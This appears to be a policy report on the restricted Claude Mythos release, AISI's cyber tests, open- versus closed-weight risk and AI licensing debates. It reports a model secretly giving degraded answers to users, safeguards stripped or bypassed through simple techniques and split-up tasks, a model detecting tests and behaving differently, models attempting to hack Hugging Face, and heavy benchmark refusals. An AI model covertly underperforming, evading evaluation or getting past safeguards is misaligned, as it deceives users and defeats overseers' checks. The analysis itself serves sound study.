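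For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document hasn't changed since April. The hashes prevent Anthropic from adding discoveries afterwards, but they don't show how serious the flaws are.

Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could also use it to look for flaws in their own and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million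 to open-source security organisations and let volunteer maintainers apply for access. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

Limiting access was meant to give defenders a head start. Its value depends on how quickly they act, and Just Security pointed out that organisations have for years taken weeks or months to install a fix after it comes out. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objected to the policy of ever-tighter access itself. A start-up that writes banking software needs to find the same flaws as JPMorganChase, but it wasn't a launch partner.

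Security specialists disagreed about the claim in the first weeks. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that Mythos seemed to be a "big deal" (*Too dangerous to release*). In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus bet that Mythos was probably not as bad as people said, and recommended a critique by the security expert Heidy Khlaaf. Nolan (2026) raised the possibility that models already on sale posed much the same risks.

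### Outside tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos scored above 85% on easier exercises, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that so did several models that were already available or nearly available. This gives Nolan's point some support for isolated tasks.

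Mythos stood out more in long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

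The simulated network was an easy target because Mythos started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also succeeded in 3 of only 10 attempts, so its long-run success rate on this test could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

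AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The first version had completed it in 3 of 10, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. The Decoder reported that the security firm XBOW also confirmed Mythos Preview's strength in analysing source code.

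Most of the flaws in April were programming mistakes. In July Anthropic announced that Mythos had done something harder and found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist future quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The person supervising the work wasn't an expert in this type of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

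HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find a hidden relationship between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of lattice symmetry would make an attack easier but had not shown whether an attacker could find one, and Mythos did. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided as a target, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack takes under four hours on a 96-core server. For the two versions proposed for real use, the estimates fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, which leaves both impractical to attack.

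Outsiders can check this result unusually easily by testing whether the program recovers a key that can sign messages. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, because larger keys would have removed its advantage over competitors. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog, called the result "very meaningful", but stressed that Mythos had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone else rather than inventing new mathematics. It was less positive about a second result, a faster but still far from practical attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher.

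The HAWK attack is strong evidence of capability but little evidence of harm. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the standards process exists to find flaws in candidates. The attack also took place under the restricted access that Anthropic had defended, and HAWK's designers learned of it in June, before the public did.

### The commercial explanations

Sceptics suggested several other reasons Anthropic may have had for holding Mythos back, including a lack of computing capacity to serve the public. The prices are consistent with a shortage. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at its simulated attack, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's list prices. A public model of the same class, released in June, cost $10 per million input tokens, according to Silicon Canals, less than half Mythos's price. But Anthropic could have rationed scarce capacity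 through price alone. It had also said in April that it needed better safeguards before a wide release, and the June model came with them. Capacity may well have contributed, but the evidence is circumstantial.

Restricted access also makes distillation harder, because a rival needs many of the model's answers. Anthropic certainly wants to prevent this. Its terms prohibit distilling Claude or using it to build competing products, which mkotlikov complained about in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. But concern about copying is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's choice of partners. Google builds competing frontier models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop their own models. A company worried mainly about copying would probably have chosen other partners, unless it trusted contracts with large American firms much more than it trusted anonymous customers.

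Enterprise sales are more plausible as a motive, or at least as a welcome side effect. Anthropic offered free use to some of the world's richest companies and, on the same day, published the price they would pay afterwards. That is a normal way to win corporate customers and to run a security programme that costs money, so the terms fit either explanation.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" that April, comparing it to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a bomb shelter for $100 million (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic had promised that same amount in free usage, so at least at first it was giving the sum away rather than charging it. Nature reported that OpenAI itself had begun offering a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after the Mythos announcement,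 and only to vetted users.

Altman had a point about the effect, since warning that a product can break into every major operating system also advertises it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) described "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" around the launch. But AISI's scores and the HAWK attack don't depend on what Anthropic hoped to gain from the publicity.

Amodei responded in October 2026 after the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February and held it back from the public until June because its safeguards weren't ready, which used up much of its lead over competitors. If that is accurate, marketing can't have been Anthropic's only motive,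 because the delay hurt its competitive position. The safeguards probably added less than four months, however, because any new model needs some testing between the end of training and its launch.

### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June. It came with classifiers, which check each request and pass any that seem to involve hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The biology classifier also flagged routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines.

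A separate safeguard, the one Konwinski objected to, covered requests about developing frontier language models. When it took effect, Fable 5 gave worse answers without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this only in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. The system card's wording, "frontier LLM development", could include help with the software a company uses to train its own model. That is much broader than distillation, or copying a model's answers, which the safeguard is often described as a defence against.

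A start-up that asks Fable 5 why its training runs keep failing can look elsewhere if the model refuses to answer. But if the model gives a plausible but inferior answer, the start-up may spend another week and thousands of dollars on a bad fix and never learn why. Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile" and thought it might interest antitrust authorities. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Will Brown, research lead at the open-model company Prime Intellect, said it felt as if Anthropic was starting "to pull the ladder up behind them". According to Fortune, AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

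Anthropic almost immediately apologised and made the restriction visible, but didn't remove it. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 now either refuses such a request or passes it to a less capable model, and notifies the user either way. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, credited Anthropic with changing quickly but wrote that this didn't fully repair the broken trust.

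Limiting this kind of help can be defended on safety grounds, since automated AI research is one of the four risks Amodei wants governments to test for. Secrecy can also be defended, because users who don't know about a filter won't try to get around it. But the restriction also protected Anthropic from competition, and because it was secret, customers couldn't tell whether it was a safety measure or sabotage. Of everything Anthropic did with Mythos and its successors in these months, this secret restriction gives the most support to critics who think the company uses safety to hold back rivals.

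### Comparing the two claims

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Attacks through unknown software flaws |
| Evidence at announcement | Writing samples | Specific flaws, some already fixed |
| Outside evidence | Reader surveys and trial propaganda | AISI's simulated attacks; the HAWK designers' confirmation |
| Similar model elsewhere | After six to nine months, from two students and their colleagues | Within months, from OpenAI |
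| Later release | Full weights after nine months | A closed public model of the same class after two months |

Anthropic's claim was better than OpenAI's in that it was easier to prove wrong. It would have been in doubt if OpenBSD's developers had found no flaw, or if Mythos had done no better than older models in AISI's network. OpenAI warned about what people might do with convincing text, and it's hard to say what result in 2019 would have refuted that.

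Outsiders confirmed that Mythos could do roughly what Anthropic said, but not that a general release in April would have caused severe harm. Nobody can observe what attacks would have followed. The launch of Fable 5 doesn't settle this either, because Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked, and soon after the launch the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

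In both cases, other developers caught up within months. Delaying a release can therefore give people some time to fix software, but not much. Whether a rule would work also depends on who catches up. In 2019, no rule could have contained GPT-2 for long without restricting people like Gokaslan and Cohen. In 2026, the first developer known to match Mythos on AISI's test was OpenAI, so a rule aimed at a handful of the largest companies would have covered it. How long such a rule would work depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

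Mythos also doesn't provide much direct evidence about open weights. Anthropic never intended to publish the model's weights, and was choosing whether to offer the closed model to about 50 organisations or to everyone. The safeguards it added before the public release depend on keeping the model closed.

Outside verification has become harder since April. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some testers of Fable 5 found that it refused about 35% of the tasks in one benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's data-retention terms would have exposed its secret questions. In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI had provided the most useful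 early check on Anthropic's claim about Mythos, but only because Anthropic gave it access.

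## Are open-weight models a greater danger than closed ones?

An open-weight model is more dangerous than a closed one with the same abilities if the closed model's developer watches for misuse, and few people on either side deny this. Once a model's weights are public, no company can stop a criminal from using it. Open weights also let AISI test a model without the developer's permission, whereas in September it lost early access to one of Anthropic's closed models. The two sides disagree about how much danger publishing the weights adds, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and whether one country's rules can do much about the danger.

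### Why nobody can undo a release

Suppose a developer learns in March that people are using its model to break into hospital networks. If the model is closed, the developer can immediately block such requests, close accounts or take the model offline. If it published the weights in February, hackers who downloaded them can keep using the model even if the developer deletes its own copy.

The main safeguard that remains in a model's published weights is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. People who have the weights can often reverse this training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Refusal training changes how the model responds but mostly leaves its knowledge in place.

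Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early, full case against publishing the most capable models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. But they expected some near-future models to be too risky to publish, at least at first.

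Seger and colleagues doubted that openness would help defenders of AI models as it tends to with ordinary software. When a programmer publishes code, strangers find its flaws, someone writes a fix, and users install it. Flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to study, and often have no simple fix. A developer that does find a fix can't make anyone install it, and a person exploiting the flaw has a reason not to. That person can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards or add harmful skills. Seger and colleagues recommended staged releases, special access for researchers and auditors, and, when the stakes are high enough, government enforcement, possibly through licensing.

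Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution, because a developer that withholds a model can publish it later but can't recall weights it has already published. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a month and has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Three months of testing that would reliably reveal the danger would cost $3 billion in delayed benefits and avoid an expected $5 billion in damage, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance of damage is only 1%, testing would avoid an expected $1 billion in damage, which doesn't justify the delay. Irreversibility therefore can't justify a release control without some evidence that the model is dangerous, since it applies equally to models that nobody worries about, such as GPT-2.

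Users also value this permanence. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that the provider can't change or discontinue a model someone depends on. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models in June, people running downloaded models kept working.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that normally take more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months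 for most of 2025.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, one of those February models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimated that the earlier GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap was roughly unchanged.

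| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | AISI test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Various | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
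| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three newer simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

AISI didn't try to get the best possible results from the open models, so it probably overestimated the lag slightly. Its estimate covers only hacking, not biology. It also measures the lag from release dates, but Anthropic says it had a Mythos-class model by February, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. People inside a frontier company therefore have longer to prepare than everyone else.

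Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' prices, one full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the four on that test, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In between, the British and American AI institutes tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well behind the frontier. One test used 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards exploiting them. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models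 by a wide margin* gives 76% for the leading American models. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot still controlled all access to the model, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with any of this, so a closed model is safer only if its developer uses that control.

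The Decoder suggested that K3 was weak at hacking, compared with its strong general scores, because of distillation. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Fable's answers would contain few on that subject. If so, the filters on closed models were also limiting the hacking ability of open ones, though only for a short time.

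In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). In December, AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June. K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These results suggest that the two models are close, though the differences are too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better. Neither could break into AISI's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models had.

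Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. So anyone who downloaded K3 in July already had the starting point for the October model, which is far better at hacking, though they didn't have Moonshot's methods or computing power. The July tests accurately measured K3 as it was, but they couldn't show what it would be able to do with more training. Seger and colleagues warned about this in 2023, when they asked developers who were deciding whether to publish a model to first consider how someone might modify it.

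Not everyone can run such a model. K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast, so just holding it in memory takes about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most teenagers with a gaming computer couldn't run it, but a criminal group that can rent chips could.

### What a release adds

A model may be able to help with something terrible and still add nothing to what a search engine or another model already offers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that earlier warnings had often skipped this comparison. They proposed a method for estimating the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

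1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that publication would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This left the case for restrictions unproven, but it did not show that the models were safe.

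The US government soon came to a similar conclusion. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to study open weights. In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised against restricting them at that time. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models.

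A cyber case and a biology case show how the method works with today's evidence.

One cyber risk of publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro is that a criminal group with access to part of a small company's network, perhaps through a stolen password, could use the model to take over the rest. Without K3.1 Pro, the group could hire a skilled hacker, trick a closed model into helping, or download a different open model. The company's defences are software updates and whatever monitoring it pays for.

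AISI's results are good evidence that K3.1 Pro could help this group. The model refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. But similar help was already free. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, and Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On Moonshot's own test, an open model from DeepSeek beat K3.1 Pro, 85.7% to 81%. The company can defend itself by installing updates quickly and watching its network, which AISI's simulated companies don't do. Nobody knows how often K3.1 Pro would succeed against a company that does.

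K3.1 Pro's marginal risk was therefore probably small, but that doesn't mean open weights as a whole add little risk. Until April 2026 no model, open or closed, had completed "The Last Ones", and by the end of July anyone could download one that had. If officials compare each release only with the one before it, each increase in risk can look small even as the total grows large. OpenAI's comparison of the full GPT-2 with the slightly smaller version already public has the same weakness.

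The right comparison depends on which developers a rule would cover. A worldwide rule could have kept both GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro off the internet, so an estimate of its effect should include the risk from both. An American rule about publishing weights would not have prevented either release.

One concern is that AI could give someone without laboratory training more help in producing a dangerous virus than the internet already does. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 153 novices either access to mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone, and had them attempt standard virology tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

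This is the best evidence so far that AI gave novices little help, but it leaves a lot of doubt because few people in either group succeeded. The results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Even if ten people had succeeded with AI and five without it, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. People with AI had numerically higher success rates on four of the five tasks. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group managed to grow cells, compared with 63% of the other group.

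If AI help adds nothing, publishing the AI can't add much either, apart from the help its safeguards blocked. So for novices and mid-2025 models, the marginal risk looks low. That may not be true for late-2026 models, or for trained biologists, who need help with different things. The fifth step is also much more worrying in biology than in cybersecurity, because defending against a new virus is harder than updating software.

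Several things have changed since NTIA's report. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025, as Centre for Future Generations notes. The most capable open models now come mainly from China, where an American publishing rule wouldn't apply. AISI and CAISI have since collected much of the cyber evidence NTIA wanted, and it shows that open models in 2026 can do things no model could do in 2024. NTIA's finding of "insufficient evidence" is therefore out of date for the models' hacking abilities, but it still holds for how much real-world damage they add. For biology, NTIA's conclusion has held up better.

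### Safeguards that survive modification

Much of this dispute would disappear if developers could publish a model without its dangerous abilities. The most obvious way to do this is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model contains little hidden knowledge for anyone to recover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The filtered models lost little of their general ability and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, which matters more now that models routinely search for documents themselves. The result also may not hold for Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters.

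Filtering has worked less well in models trained on genetic sequences than in those trained on ordinary text. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but researchers later partly restored the missing abilities by retraining the published model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them, and that AI coding assistants are reducing the expertise adversaries need.

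Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before the open release and compared the result with an unfiltered version. The unfiltered model solved 90.5% of Moonshot's exploit tasks, and the filtered one solved 81%. Since K3 had solved 33.3%, filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. A likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and fix a mistake in a program already has most of the skill needed to exploit it, and developers want the models they publish to be able to program.

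Modular training, a newer idea, generally aims to confine a certain kind of knowledge to one part of the network so that the developer can remove that part before publishing the rest. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Amodei described the company's research on this with AE Studio, an AI consultancy, as promising, but he gave no results.

AISI says no current approach guarantees safety, but thinks combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to check whether these approaches have worked. In biosecurity exercises, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found signs of this in 29% of K3's runs on one version of the test, nearly eight times the rate of any other model. A refusal in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model may behave differently elsewhere.

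### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The companies that signed the July letter on open weights argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He worried most about biology, where he thought a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

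In cybersecurity, defenders have a better chance because they can search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that restricted access works, but the number is still large. Once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers gain nothing from a model that can find it. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, so the same discovery may protect a bank that installs the fix quickly and endanger a rural hospital that doesn't.

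Biology has no equivalent of a software update. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to produce and distribute, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once. Amodei's argument is convincing if a model can provide the help an attacker lacks, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is the best reason to doubt that models could do so in 2025. The trial's results are compatible with his argument, because it tested models less capable than the ones he is concerned about.

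Defenders sometimes need open models in particular. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off. A closed model's filters may hinder such work, since analysing an attack can look much like preparing one. AISI's own transparency team also needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

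Dependence on closed models is also dangerous. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper, now considers this the clearest argument for open models because they help keep power from concentrating in a few hands, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Her view is consistent with her earlier warning, since a society can reasonably fear both an attack with a published model and a handful of companies controlling a technology everyone needs. Concentrated power usually develops slowly enough for voters and courts to respond, unlike a pandemic, but it can be just as hard to reverse.

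### Misuse and theft so far

The best-documented major attack with AI used a closed model, so keeping a model closed evidently doesn't prevent serious misuse. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in a large espionage campaign. They divided the attack into smaller tasks and automated 80–90% of the work.

But Anthropic found out about the campaign because it could see how people were using Claude. Hackers who ran a downloaded model on their own computers would leave no such record, so a count of known incidents will make closed models look worse than they are. The known cases of open-model misuse are vague as a result. The Centre for Future Generations mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite a licence that prohibited it. In July 2025 the Centre said nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models.

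GLM-5.3 is a harder test of the warnings because its hacking ability was close to that of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed on protected Claude models. Yet Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though a month is short and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. If Anthropic was right that withholding Mythos Preview prevented serious harm, signs of that harm should appear as similar models spread, and a few more months without them would count against Anthropic's claim.

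Closed weights can also leak. In early 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The leak was as permanent as a deliberate release. A careful company can guard its weights better than Meta did when it was sending copies to outsiders, but a rule that only prohibits publication does not prevent theft. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, so the public may never learn that the safeguards are gone.

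### What a short lag means for release controls

A lag of four to seven months weakens the case for a national release control. Suppose the United States had prohibited American developers from publishing any model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Criminals could still have downloaded GLM-5.3 in August. The rule would have blocked American models that people might have preferred to Chinese ones, and done very little to stop hackers from getting help.

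A company that installs updates within weeks can fix many flaws with five months' warning from a closed model, but that isn't enough time to replace old hospital equipment or to develop, produce and distribute a new vaccine.

The same short lag is the strongest argument for acting early. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open models in 2027, Martin reports. No government can recall a model's weights once they are public, whatever evidence of harm it has, so waiting for a disaster would mean deciding too late. Testing for a dangerous ability is most useful when it first appears in a closed model, a few months before anyone can download it.

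Such tests can prevent irreversible harm only if they lead to action wherever the next open model comes from. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Moonshot's decision to filter K3.1 Pro is a modest sign that Chinese developers take such concerns seriously. But the company still published a model about as good at hacking as the one Anthropic had restricted in June, which shows the limits of relying on voluntary restraint.

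## Have the leading labs lobbied for rules that would hurt their rivals?

The heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly and publicly asked for rules that would be easier for them to meet than for a small competitor. When legislators wrote bills, the same companies often tried to weaken them or replace them with something milder. Both records are relevant to the charge of regulatory capture, but the lobbying on bills carries more weight because a letter asking for an amendment can change a law, while testimony to a Senate committee is not binding.

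### The 2023 licensing debate

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do as "queen or king for a day". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the license, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever before pleading with Congress to regulate them.

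Altman said several times that he wanted to spare small developers. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a law shouldn't stop smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale researchers. He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used in training, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He named one peril of an agency as a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He also said that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023.

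Altman's exemption, though, was for weak models, whether open or closed. An open-source developer would have needed no license while its models stayed well behind OpenAI's, but would have needed one as soon as they caught up. That would have restricted open developers little in 2023, but it would restrict them much more now that open models trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier had benefits as well as dangers, because there would be fewer to watch. He was right about that benefit, but OpenAI was one of the companies at the frontier.

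At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, who supported licensing and wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, warned about regulatory capture. He feared that officials might achieve nothing except to "keep out the little players". Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and suggested letting injured people sue instead.

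Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a detailed case for licensing. Seven of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although the paper notes that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorsed all of it. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some means of enforcement, which might include a license to release a frontier model and perhaps another to train one. It argued that licensing would be excessive for the models of the time and justified only where other measures seemed inadequate.

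Anderljung and colleagues also warned that, under their own proposal, licenses could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and regulators who relied on industry expertise could be captured. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry. These safeguards suggest that the proposal was not meant to exclude competitors.

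But one of their recommended safety practices would have been a serious problem for open developers. They wanted companies to be able to withdraw a released model quickly, for example "by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". Nobody can withdraw published weights, so if a law required this practice, a subsidy wouldn't help an open-weight developer comply.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the paper and published a long reply within the month. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never help a criminal. A regulator who insists on a safe model must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service built on it, such as ChatGPT. The company's own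 staff would keep full access. If AI became very powerful, he argued, everyone else would want that access too, and some would steal the weights or spend the roughly $100 million he thought a new model would cost. The rule would then exclude the public but not people who were rich enough to build a model or willing to steal one.

Howard thought a licensing board would be an obvious target for capture, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with models, especially in fields like medicine, and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

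Howard's worry about insiders has held up well. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model months before the public did, and Anthropic chose who else could use it. His claim that models do harm only when used, not while being developed, looks weaker. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for a legal duty to notify the victims when a model breaks into another organisation's systems during development or testing. Howard also thought volunteers could get around limits on computing by linking their gaming computers, but so far the open models closest to the frontier have come from well-funded companies.

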